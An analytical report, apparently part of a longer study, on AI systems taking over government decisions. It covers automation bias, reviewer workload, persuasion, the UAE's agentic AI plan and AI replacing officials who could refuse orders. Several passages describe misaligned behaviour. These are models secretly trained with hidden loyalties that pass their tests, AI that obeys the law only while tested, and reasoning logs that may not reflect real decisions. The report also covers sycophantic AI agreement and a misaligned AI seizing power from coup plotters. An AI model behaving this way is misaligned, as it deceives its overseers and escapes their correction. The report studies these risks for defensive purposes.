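These results are reassuring only in that people deferred to the algorithm no more than to human experts. That would also be true of an official who signs whatever any expert sends her. If AI replaces the experts, the same deference is enough to hand the decision to AI.

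Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants then received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. After advice from the AI, people who knew least about AI switched 20% of the time, people with moderate knowledge 25%, and people who knew most 16%. A little knowledge seems to make people more deferential than none, although these figures include people who followed good advice as well as bad.

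Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the survey respondents 18.2%. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the gap. Skill may also have contributed. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the survey respondents only 52%, about what guessing would achieve, and people who are guessing have little reason to defend their answers. The gap remained after adjustment for practice scores, but the cadets also took the test three years later, attended a single academy and were mostly men, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of their training.

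In both groups, people rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. This may not count against the scenarios, because the experiment differed from office work in two ways. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and roughly half of the advice was wrong by design. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. An official who has watched a system get 500 cases right has good reason to trust it with the next one, but she would have trouble noticing if it got that one wrong.

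Language models add fluent explanations with references, which the aircraft experiments lacked. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions about cases with 70.8% accuracy alone and 82.6% with a language model's help. They adopted correct advice 34% of the time when it came without a supporting citation and 77% of the time when it came with one. They resisted wrong advice 92% of the time without a supporting citation but only 35% of the time with one. The physicians themselves judged whether a citation supported the answer, and some may have decided that it did because the answer had already convinced them. Even so, a draft decision that cites three court rulings will probably get less scrutiny than one that cites none.

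Experience with chatbots may not help people when a chatbot is wrong. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more, or were more familiar with them, did worse in such cases. There is little evidence on officials who use language models. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) mentions a randomised trial in which chatbots helped social-service caseworkers answer factual questions, provided that the chatbots were accurate.

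### Too little time to check

In 2010, the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the armed forces. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot else to attend to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. Most approval screens probably discourage corrections in the same way, since approving takes one click and rejecting requires a written reason. *Computer Says No* (2021) reports that lightening people's workload and holding them personally accountable for their decisions both reduce automation bias.

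Giving reviewers a lighter workload costs money. Suppose an AI system makes one million benefit decisions a year and each reviewer works 1,500 hours.

| Review | Hours a year | Reviewers needed | Cases per full-time reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case, 10 minutes each | 166,667 | 112 | 9,000 |
| Every case, 30 seconds each | 8,333 | 6 | 180,000 |
| A random 5% of cases, 10 minutes each | 8,333 | 6 | 9,000 |

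An agency that bought the system to save on staff will not want to hire 112 people to check it. With six, it can still say that a person approves every decision. Thirty seconds is a plausible figure. The people who checked Consult, the British government's tool for sorting consultation responses, took a median of about 20 seconds per answer, though a benefit file is much longer than most of those answers.

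The options in the last two rows of the table cost the same. If the AI gets 1% of cases wrong, it makes 10,000 mistakes a year. Six hurried reviewers who notice one mistake in ten would stop 1,000 of them. Six careful reviewers who see 5% of the cases would come across only 500 mistakes, and would stop 450 if they noticed nine in ten. So a claimant is better off with the hurried reviewers. But the careful reviewers would learn why the system fails. If 300 of the 450 mistakes they stopped came from one misread rule about part-time work, the agency could correct that rule for everyone. With careful reviewers, the agency would also have to admit that the AI decides 95% of cases alone.

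The American army has already reduced staff on this scale. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System to help find and identify targets, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed over 2,000 people in the Iraq war. If the 20 handle as many targets as that cell did, each of them is responsible for a hundred times as many. They could still be checking targets carefully, because the software may have replaced mostly clerical work.

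A fast approval doesn't always mean that nobody decided. According to early reports, Israeli officers had only seconds to approve targets that an AI system called Lavender suggested in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the strikes reflected how much uncertainty commanders had agreed to accept. If so, people made the important decision beforehand, when they set that limit. An agency could do the same with benefits by deciding how sure the AI must be before it refuses a claim, and officials should spend far more than ten minutes on that decision.

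### Losing the skill to disagree

Even reviewers with time and a suspicious temperament need to know what a good decision looks like. The first people to review an AI's work usually did that work themselves for years. If a tenth of them leave each year and their replacements have never decided a case unaided, then after seven years fewer than half of the staff will have that experience.

Losing a skill doesn't always matter. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. In their view, a lost skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to judge what they value or to act on it. An official who forgets how to calculate a pension by hand has lost little, because anybody can check the sum with another program.

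It's different where the work takes judgement. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) tested language models on records from a large Canadian child welfare agency. The models could trace the themes of a case over time, but they could not correctly identify the notes relevant to the goals set for the family, especially in complicated cases, because that took discretion grounded in social-work practice. A caseworker who has read only summaries for ten years would probably not notice if a summary left out the most important note.

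Medicine provides some direct evidence of skill loss. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors at Polish clinics did without AI before and after the clinics adopted an AI assistant. The doctors found precancerous growths in about 28% of the earlier colonoscopies and about 22% of the later ones. The study did not assign doctors at random, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop, but it appeared within months and among experienced doctors.

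Skill loss matters most in the slow scenarios. In AI 2027, officials go from buying the AI's help to obeying it in less than two years, so nearly everyone in government still remembers how to work without it. The harm in that scenario comes mostly from misplaced trust and lack of time. A government that expects a slow scenario could have officials decide some cases unaided every month, as pilots practise landing by hand, but it would have to pay for those hours even when the AI would have done better.

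### Persuasion and flattery

An AI that makes recommendations could also argue for them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who tried to change their minds, and rated it again. The AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, four of whom were world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In a separate test with real money, the AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

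The AI seems to have won by writing more, and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Participants who were told more falsehoods were hardly any more likely to suspect that their partner had made things up.

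Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, which may be the most relevant result for a minister. The participants were online volunteers who chatted with strangers, typically for 14 minutes, about policies they had no power over. A minister has officials, party colleagues and lobbyists to contradict the AI before she signs anything, and she may know the subject well, which slightly reduced the AI's advantage in the study. But if she consults the same system every morning, the effect won't have months to fade, and nobody has tested such daily use. A cabinet office could limit AI advice to one page, but the restriction in the study slowed the AI's replies as well as shortening them, and the AI still matched some of the best debaters in the world.

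To study what happens when nobody has told the AI to persuade, Sharma and colleagues had AI models classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. About one conversation in 2,000 (0.048%) showed signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and 0.018% showed that a user had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had written and regretting it. These are probably undercounts, because people seldom return to a chatbot to report a regret. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for such harm, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

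The study doesn't identify ministers or officials, and a question about water regulation has little in common with one about a failing marriage. A rate per conversation also doesn't measure how many people were harmed, since a few heavy users may account for most of the cases. The way the distortion happened carries over better. Most often the AI had agreed too warmly with what users already believed rather than talking them into anything new, and users rated such conversations more favorably than average. A minister who picks her AI adviser because she likes it may end up with one that agrees with her, in which case her decisions would still be her own but nobody would have tested them.

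### What a 1% override rate can mean

Agencies that use AI can easily count how often reviewers overrule it. In another invented example, two agencies each make a million decisions a year, and reviewers at both overrule 1% of the AI's recommendations.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations that are wrong | 1% | 10% |
| Share of wrong recommendations that reviewers stop | 100% | 10% |
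| Recommendations overruled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong decisions that reach the public | 0 | 90,000 |
| Expected catch from 200 planted errors | 200 | 20 |

Agency A has an excellent system and excellent reviewers. Agency B has a poor system and reviewers who are barely looking, yet its annual report could print the same 1%. In general, if the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and reviewers overrule a share *c* of its wrong recommendations and *f* of its right ones, the override rate is

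*ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*

The overrule rate alone is not enough to work out three unknowns. A higher rate isn't necessarily better, because reviewers can raise it by rejecting good recommendations, as the cadets often did. If a government ordered its reviewers to overrule at least 5% of cases, they would soon do so, whether or not that many recommendations were wrong.

The ambiguity also affects the simplest test for an AI-run state, which is to remove human approval and count how many decisions change. People can control a system they rarely overrule, as long as they would overrule it when it mattered. At both agencies the test would change 1% of decisions, although the reviewers at Agency A would stop the AI if it began to go wrong and those at Agency B would mostly let it continue.

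The agency can measure whether reviewers would catch wrong recommendations by seeding some. It takes 200 old cases whose correct outcome it knows, attaches a wrong recommendation to each, mixes them into the reviewers' normal work, and withdraws them before any letter goes out. At 30 seconds a case, this takes 100 minutes of reviewing time. If reviewers catch 20 of the 200, *c* is about 10%, and if they rarely reject good recommendations, the AI's true error rate is about 1% divided by 10%, or 10%. With so few cases, the real figure could be anywhere from about 7% to 15%, but that is precise enough to tell Agency B from Agency A. Kahn and colleagues planted wrong advice at random in a similar way, and airports routinely project images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of ordinary luggage.

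The planted errors have to resemble the AI's real ones. If an agency plants obvious errors, such as approving a pension for a man born in 1790, any reviewer will catch them and the score will be too high. People who don't work for the AI's supplier should choose the errors, though they can't include kinds of mistake that nobody has thought of. Frequent planting may also make reviewers more alert, which is a benefit as long as the agency keeps doing it.

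Seeding works for permits and pensions because somebody can establish the right answer. An official could also put a false trade figure in a minister's AI briefing to see whether she notices, but old cases don't contain the correct answer to whether her country should sign a treaty or keep racing a rival. Decisions of that kind matter most in AI 2027, and for them a minister who pays attention and agrees with good advice would leave the same record as one who approves everything without paying attention.

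## When AI agents carry out decisions: the United Arab Emirates' plan

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) wants AI agents to do half of its government's work by April 2028, in some cases without an official approving each decision. Its plan is the closest thing so far to a real test of the scenarios, but it has barely begun. By the end of November 2026, the federal government had a target, a strategy, a software platform and agents that seem mostly to help its staff.

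### From a target to a platform

On 23 April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that half of the government's sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents ("agentic AI") within two years. The order came from the country's president. According to WAM's *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), the government would judge ministers and heads of agencies during those two years on how well and how fast they made the change.

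On 18 May the Cabinet told every ministry and federal agency to form a team under its own minister or head. These teams would also set targets and choose the indicators for judging the results, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026). The government grades ministers on speed, so they would be helping to decide how speed is measured, which gives them a reason to prefer an easy measure.

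Two days later the government launched its first four agents. Their tasks, as listed in WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects, key features* (2026), are modest:

- The procurement agent helps purchasing staff work faster.
- The tax auditing agent helps to verify data and review tax cases.
- The customer service agent finds information for employees who answer the public.
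- The technical support agent manages IT services and helps technicians fix faults.

Only the technical support agent seems to run anything by itself, although Khaleej Times headlined its report on all four *UAE rolls out 4 AI agents to run public services* (2026). The tax agent could become the most important of them if it ever chooses whom to audit, because that decision matters to people even if human inspectors do the rest.

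Months of preparation followed. The project's first phase was spent training staff and listing, assessing and ranking the government's services and tasks, according to Al Bayan's *المجلس الوزاري للذكاء الاصطناعي والتنمية يستعرض المرحلة الثانية من مشروع الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic newspaper report on the second phase.

On 25 November the Cabinet approved a strategy and FedAI, a shared platform on which ministries can build and run agents. It also told all federal bodies to connect their services to Mira, an AI assistant that will open to the public in March 2027, eleven months into the two years. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) lists a 90% improvement in the quality and accuracy of the government's work among the goals. If that means 90% more correct decisions, an office that now gets 60% right would have to get 114% right,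 which is impossible. The Cabinet may mean that it wants to remove 90% of the errors, which is possible but would be a major achievement.

### What would count as half

In April, Sheikh Mohammed wanted agents for "autonomous execution and decision-making". He also said that AI models could now carry out a series of actions "without human intervention", but he was describing the technology, not setting the target. He used equally strong wording in Arabic, calling the models "self-executing and self-leading" in Emarat Al Youm's *محمد بن راشد يعلن منظومة حكومية جديدة للتحول إلى الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

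By 18 May the official Arabic name for the same technology was "assistive AI", as in Emarat Al Youm's *برئاسة محمد بن راشد.. مجلس الوزراء يعتمد إطار تطبيق الذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد* (2026). In November the Cabinet aimed to move half of government operations, services and procedures to "models supported by Agentic AI".

This looks like a retreat, but the evidence is mixed. The May report prints the English words "Agentic AI" next to the new Arabic name, so the government may just have found a friendlier translation. The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) still describes FedAI as a way for AI to manage government processes with little human intervention. Either way, the later wording makes the target much easier for ministries to meet. The table gives one reasonable reading of each version.

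| Official wording | When a service would count | Degree of delegation needed | Would the tax agent count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Autonomous execution and decision-making" (April) | Agents settle most cases, including refusals, and no official sees them | Decides and acts alone | No |
| "Agentic AI systems and operation models" (May) | Agents do most of the steps, even if an official approves the result | Decides subject to approval | Only if it reaches a verdict |
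| "Models supported by Agentic AI" (November) | An agent helps at some stage | Advises | Yes |

The result also depends on whether the government counts services or cases. Suppose a ministry offers 100 services and handles a million cases a year, 900,000 of them in its ten busiest services. If it moves 50 of the other services to agents, it has converted half of its services but probably only about 6% of its cases. If it moves the ten busiest instead, it has converted 90% of its cases but is still 40 services short of half.

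The government could clear this up by publishing three numbers for each service: how many cases agents closed without an official, how many of those they refused, and how many refusals were later overturned. Refusals matter most, because an agent that approves the easy cases and passes the rest to staff saves a lot of time without exercising much power over anybody.

### Services that are too risky

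Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, told a World Economic Forum meeting in Dubai that about 70% of government services had some tolerance for AI. He said the government was "not even looking at" the other 30%, because the risk of a mistake was higher than it would accept. According to Gulf News' *Every federal AI agent will be monitored as UAE moves to automate*, he also said that any decision affecting a person's livelihood was a red line.

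Sorting services by how much harm a wrong decision would do is sensible. But to convert half of all services, the government needs to convert five of every seven that are suited to AI at all, and some of those may be suited to only a little. Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services* reports that the president's office and the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs have set themselves targets of 75%. This may be because they have more low-risk work than other departments.

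Emarat Al Youm's version of the May decision applies the 50% target to each ministry separately. A ministry that mostly pays benefits might judge 60 of its 100 services too risky to convert, leaving at most 40. Its minister would then have to miss the target, make up the difference with internal work such as payroll, or reclassify ten of the 60 as safe enough to convert. The last option will be tempting because the government judges the minister on speed.

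Al Olama said the government had chosen 50% because it had mapped all of its services. But Sheikh Mohammed announced the target in April, and officials were still mapping services and operations across federal bodies in June, according to WAM's *UAE Government holds agentic AI workshop with participation of 50 federal entities* (2026). The government may have done an earlier, rougher survey. If it didn't, it set the target first and the risk assessment had to fit it.

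The red line is also hard to draw. Mira will concentrate at first on work permits, passports, health care and education, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). About nine in ten residents of the UAE are foreigners, and a foreign worker generally can't stay and earn a living there without a permit. The red line holds if Mira fills in the renewal form and an official decides, but an agent that can refuse the renewal is deciding directly about somebody's livelihood.

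### The control tower

Al Olama's main safeguard is an "agent control tower". Every agent in the federal government has to connect to it, and the tower records each action and the reasoning behind it. AI systems and people continuously audit the records to check that agents stay within their authority. Al Olama compared the permissions to those in a bank, where one employee enters a payment and another has to release it. For example, an agent might renew a document alone but need approval for anything riskier.

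If the tower works as he describes, its records will be far better than those British departments kept of Redbox. An investigator could reconstruct what an agent did to a particular person and search for the same mistake in other ministries.

But an AI model's written reasoning is not always what determined its answer. Checking whether agents stay within their authority would also miss harm caused by a bad instruction. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income by spreading their annual income evenly over the year, and sent debt notices to people whose pay had merely gone up and down. The software did what the government wanted, so a control tower would have recorded hundreds of thousands of authorised actions and nothing suspicious.

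People can read only a tiny part of the records. Government bodies in the UAE completed over 308 million digital transactions in a year, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). If agents handled half of them, and auditors spent ten minutes on each and worked 1,500 hours a year, a full check would take about 17,000 auditors, while the whole federal government has 80,000 employees. Checking one transaction in a thousand would take only 17 auditors and give a good estimate of the overall error rate, but it could easily miss a rare fault. If a mistake occurred in one transaction out of 100,000, it would affect 1,540 transactions a year, and the auditors would have about a one in five chance of seeing none of them.

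The government's other goals will put pressure on human checks. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister in charge of the project, wants those 80,000 employees to produce as much as 800,000 and complex decisions to be made ten times faster, according to WAM's *Al Gergawi* (2026). An official who now spends an hour on each case would have six minutes if she had to approve ten times as many, which is enough only if most of the hour was clerical work.

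### What the reported results show

The government bodies themselves supply the results that officials cite most, and WAM, the state news agency, reports them. WAM acknowledges that some services are still in development and that people keep oversight "where required".

| Reported result | Run by | Degree of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| The TAMM platform renews some licences and medical appointments automatically | Abu Dhabi | Acts alone, but probably with little judgement involved |
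| TAMM processes 95% of requests using AI | Abu Dhabi | Unknown: anything from sorting requests to deciding them |
| The electricity and water authority made 16 of its 21 services "autonomous" in under 90 days | Dubai | Acts alone on some routine steps, at most |
| An AI assistant completed a trade licence renewal | Ajman | Acts alone, or subject to approval |

If the rule is that a licence continues as long as the holder has paid and broken no conditions, ordinary software can renew it automatically, as it does magazine subscriptions. This helps people who forget to renew, but the government has not handed over any judgement.

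The 95% figure is the most impressive but also the least informative, because it can cover very different uses of AI. A request counts as processed "using AI" if a model only reads it and sends it to the right department, where an official does everything else, but also if the model itself refuses the request. WAM reports separately that conversational AI has completed 1.9 million cases on TAMM, but nobody can calculate what share that is without the total number of requests.

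Thirteen of the 16 autonomous services in Dubai use the same "payment reconciliation framework", which matches money received with the bills it was meant to pay. Utilities have done this by computer for decades. The other three services connect customers to electricity and water and respond to technical reports. Because the authority counts services rather than decisions, one improvement to the payment system may account for most of the 76% it reports.

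The best example of an agent is the one that renews licences in Ajman, one of the smaller emirates. It contacts the owner before the licence expires, arranges a new tenancy contract with the municipal department if the old one has run out, and then completes the renewal. These steps involve two offices, and previously an official had to do them or a customer had to chase them. But the owner wants the renewal, so the example doesn't show how an agent would handle the hard case, an owner whose business the city wants to close.

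Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Ajman run all of these services, but the 50% target applies to the federal government. The best evidence for the federal government is still the four agents from May and the about 140 AI assistants that Al Gergawi said his ministry was using. None of this shows agents making important decisions alone.

### The critics and the government's answer

Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, a former digital minister of Slovenia, called the plan reckless in a Project Syndicate article in April 2026. They argue that an agent's mistake can harm thousands of people before anyone notices, whereas a caseworker's mistake harms one. They add that agents decide in a sequence of steps, so a mistake may be impossible to trace by the time it hurts someone. They also argue that the burden of proof shifts to citizens, who have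 to show a machine that they did nothing wrong.

Their examples include the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, which affected about 35,000 families, and Robodebt, through which the Australian government sought A$1.7 billion from 433,000 people, or about A$3,900 each. They also include Arkansas and Idaho, where algorithms replaced nurses' assessments and cut the home care of severely disabled people by 20% to 50%.

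However, Robodebt and the American formulas used nothing like a modern AI agent. They applied bad rules to very many people who had no good way to appeal. An agent that could read a payslip might have caught Robodebt's errors, so these cases aren't evidence that agents would do worse. But they show what happens when a government automates decisions about people who can't easily object, and that part of the criticism applies to the UAE whatever software it uses.

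Ramos and Stojmenova Duh also object that speed of adoption is "a vendor's metric". This may be their best point, because it concerns ministers' incentives, not the quality of the technology. A minister who protects the public by delaying a faulty agent for six months gets a worse assessment for it.

The government doesn't seem to have answered these objections directly, but its later statements address some of them. Al Olama said that if an agent harms a citizen, the institution that deployed it is responsible. The control tower is meant to make decisions traceable, and the red line to keep agents from causing the worst harms. Under a design guide from August, described in Khaleej Times' *UAE launches unified guide for designing government services powered by Agentic AI* (2026), ministries should get the customer's approval before an agent acts, let her object or make corrections, and pass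 unusual cases to an employee.

These rules work well for people who have asked for something, but they don't help much when the government acts against them, since people don't approve their own audits or ask the state to freeze their benefits. The guide also leaves the government to hear objections to its own agents. Courts ordered a halt to the American care systems. Journalists and members of parliament exposed the Dutch scandal, which brought down the government, and Australia set up its Royal Commission after voters had elected a new government. The press and courts in the UAE are much less independent, and a foreign worker whose residence depends on a permit has good reason not to complain loudly. A lack of scandals there would therefore be weak evidence that the agents work well.

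### Why the UAE is a weak guide to democracies

The UAE is also small, rich and centralised. Its Cabinet can give every ministry the same order in one meeting. The American federal government, by contrast, employs around two million civilians in agencies that Congress created by separate laws and can defend against the president. The UAE's only national assembly is advisory. The rulers of the emirates appoint half of its 40 members and choose who may vote for the rest, so an opposition party can't campaign against the agents or promise to switch them off.

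The UAE also cannot show whether a government serves its people less once AI makes their taxes unnecessary, because its government relies largely on oil revenue and has never taxed wages.

The plan is more useful as a test of speed. Few governments have as much money as the UAE's, as few people able to block a decision, or ministers with such strong reasons to hurry. If agents there are still mostly helping staff in April 2028, it will be hard to believe that a large democracy could have handed over most of its decisions by then with similar technology. Success would be weaker evidence about democracies, because it could be due to features they lack.

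Democracies may feel the effects anyway. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh expect other governments to come under pressure to follow, and the companies involved will have products to sell them. Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle and Amazon Web Services are among the nine firms that will train the UAE's federal staff, according to WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026). All four already supply governments in Europe and America. A tax authority in a democracy might be reluctant to develop an auditing agent but willing to buy one that has already worked through a million cases in Abu Dhabi. It would need to find out how many taxpayers there had been able to challenge the results.

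## Replacing the officials, police and soldiers who could refuse an order

If a president told the tax authority to audit his critics, some inspectors would refuse, some would deliberately lose the files, and one might tell a newspaper. An AI agent would start the audits unless somebody had built it to refuse. Rulers have always had to work through other people, and this limits what they can do because those people can refuse. The sixteenth-century French writer Étienne de La Boétie observed that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands of his own, and that his subjects lend him the rest. This limit doesn't depend on the ruler needing people's taxes or labour, so it holds even in a country whose government is funded by oil.

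A ruler who expects his generals to refuse an order won't give it, so most known refusals happened when a ruler misjudged his forces or was desperate. The historical record therefore probably understates how much the possibility of refusal protects people.

### When people refused and when they didn't

In March 1920 mutinous troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing politician, as chancellor. Army commanders refused to fire on the mutineers, and the elected government fled. But civil servants wouldn't carry out Kapp's instructions, the central bank wouldn't give him money, and the unions called a general strike. He gave up after four days. Refusals to obey had nearly ended German democracy and then helped to save it. If machines that obeyed the elected government had replaced the soldiers, they would have stopped Kapp on the first day. But he would have stayed in power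 if the civil servants had been replaced by machines that obeyed whoever occupied the chancellery.

Hardliners in Moscow failed in a similar way in August 1991. They detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and sent tanks into the city, but special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

One person's refusal usually achieves much less. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, the commander of China's 38th Army, refused to lead it against the demonstrators in Beijing. He went to prison, other officers took over, and the 38th Army fought its way into the city in early June.

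Sometimes hardly anyone refuses an order to kill, even when refusing is safe. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion offered to excuse any of his men who didn't feel up to shooting the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village. According to the historian Christopher Browning, only about a dozen of nearly 500 accepted at once, though more dropped out after the killing began. The battalion shot about 1,500 people. An AI trained never to kill civilians might have refused every time, so replacing people with machines wouldn't necessarily make atrocities easier.

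Replacing soldiers with copies of one AI makes the outcome more uniform. In October 1956 an Israeli border police commander ordered his platoons to shoot Arab villagers who broke a new curfew. Many villagers had not heard about the curfew because they were still at work. In most of the villages the platoons let people go home, but in Kafr Qasim the platoon obeyed and killed almost fifty. If copies of one AI had commanded every platoon, they would probably have behaved the same way everywhere, and there would have been either no massacre or several.

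Rulers have long tried to recruit people who won't refuse orders. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy hires many of its police from abroad, and in 2011 they helped put down protests by a mostly Shia population. But foreign police still need wages and may go home if the ruler looks likely to lose. Obedient AI would be more dependable, and the ruler could copy it.

### Obedience to a few people or to nobody

If AI replaced the officials, police and soldiers who can refuse orders, the state could end up controlled by a few people or by nobody. A protester arrested by a police drone might not notice the difference. But the drones could be called off only if someone controlled the AI. The few people in control could do it, and a rival or successor might one day do so.

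Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, are mainly concerned with small groups that take power through AI. They describe three ways in which this could happen:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that answer to him personally.
- **Hidden loyalty.** Somebody at an AI company, or a spy with access to its computers, secretly trains a model to serve him. The model passes its tests, and the army buys it. If it helps to build later models, it can pass the loyalty on.
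- **Exclusive access.** A handful of people have sole use of AI that far outperforms humans at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and they outmanoeuvre everyone else.

Under the proposed safeguards, developers and governments would adopt rules against AI helping anyone seize power illegally, and no single official would control a large share of the military's AI. Outside experts would inspect models for hidden loyalties, and companies would protect their systems from tampering, including by their own senior staff. Several bodies would have access to the most capable AI, and governments would buy AI from more than one company.

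Most of these measures require powerful people to accept limits on themselves. They may be most willing to do so now, while none of them knows who would be in a position to attempt a coup. If a government buys from several companies, a hidden loyalty in one company's model would not affect the others, but a government that dislikes one company's refusals can also switch to another.

Preventing a takeover by AI can make a coup by people easier, and vice versa. A developer who worries about losing control of AI might train it to accept every instruction from its authorised operators, which would help an operator who was plotting a coup. An AI that can refuse orders protects better against the plotter, but people may struggle to correct it if its judgement is bad. One compromise is an AI that can decline to act but never resists being switched off or retrained. A plotter could still retrain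 it to obey, but would need time and skilled accomplices, who might refuse to help.

Anyone who uses AI to seize power also risks losing that power to the AI. A LessWrong comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotters would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use people to control it, which would make it very easy for a misaligned system to take over. The few people controlling the state could then lose control of it without the public noticing.

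### An AI that refuses illegal orders

An AI that can refuse orders needs a standard for when to do so. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes the law, which has the advantage that neither the AI company nor the official giving the order made it up for that order. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that this should be settled before governments entrust AI agents with power. Someone would have to verify that the agents obey the law even when instructed to break it.

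As O'Keefe (2025) points out in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, however, the law imposes duties on persons, so an AI agent told to follow it currently has no legal duties to obey. One way round this is to ask whether the act would be illegal if a human official did it. O'Keefe and colleagues would go further and give AI agents legal duties without making them persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, thinks existing law could accommodate this but is more doubtful about the engineering, because an AI might obey the law only while people are testing it.

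A harder objection is that somebody has to decide what the law requires. Suppose an interior minister orders police drones to clear a square under an emergency decree that the opposition calls unconstitutional. If the AI relies on its own reading of the constitution, a company's software may overrule an elected government. If it accepts the opinion of the minister's lawyers, it gives the protesters little protection, because governments can usually find a lawyer who agrees with them. In 2002, for example, lawyers at the US Justice Department advised that the CIA could legally waterboard a prisoner. Waiting for a court to rule is safer in this case, but could be disastrous if the drones were facing an armed mob.

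Soldiers have the same problem, and the Israeli court that tried the Kafr Qasim killers partly answered it by ruling that a soldier must refuse an order so plainly illegal that a black flag seems to fly over it. An AI could likewise refuse flagrant crimes, such as shooting unarmed villagers on their way home, and refer doubtful orders to a judge when there is time. This seems the most workable version of the proposal, though it would do little against a leader who changes the law first. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws on its own, and an AI that followed German law would have enforced the race laws of 1935.

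### How many people a strike still takes

Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell of over 2,000. This claim probably comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the 18th Airborne Corps adopted such software. According to Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained*, the 20 soldiers did this in exercises, so the result doesn't show that 20 people could run the targeting in a real war.

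The American military seems to have used Maven mostly to strike more targets, not to employ fewer people. More than 20,000 military personnel were using the system by mid-2025, Republic World reports. Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That is ten times what was possible before the system existed, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* reports that people still made the decision to fire.

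But if targeting cells did shrink to 20 people, a commander could be much choosier about whom he put in them. Suppose one soldier in a hundred would carry out any order, in an army of 100,000. That makes 1,000 soldiers, only half of what a cell of 2,000 needs but enough to fill fifty cells of 20. The commander would still depend on pilots, sailors and mechanics, but most of them can't tell from a set of coordinates whether a building is a barracks or a newspaper office, and the software does the work of the analysts who can.

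Speed also makes refusal harder, because nobody can object to a target they haven't had time to examine. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, though each may have had far more attention than that, since many people were working at once and planners had probably picked some of the targets long before. Still, O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the total reached 13,000 within a month, and that former officials think the people behind such systems may be unable to keep up.

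Maven would be of limited use in a coup at home. Somebody has to guard the ministries, run the television stations and face the crowds, and no army yet has machines that can do all of that.

### The company that refused

When the war with Iran began, Maven relied partly on Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic let the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, use Claude for weapons development, foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). But the company's terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

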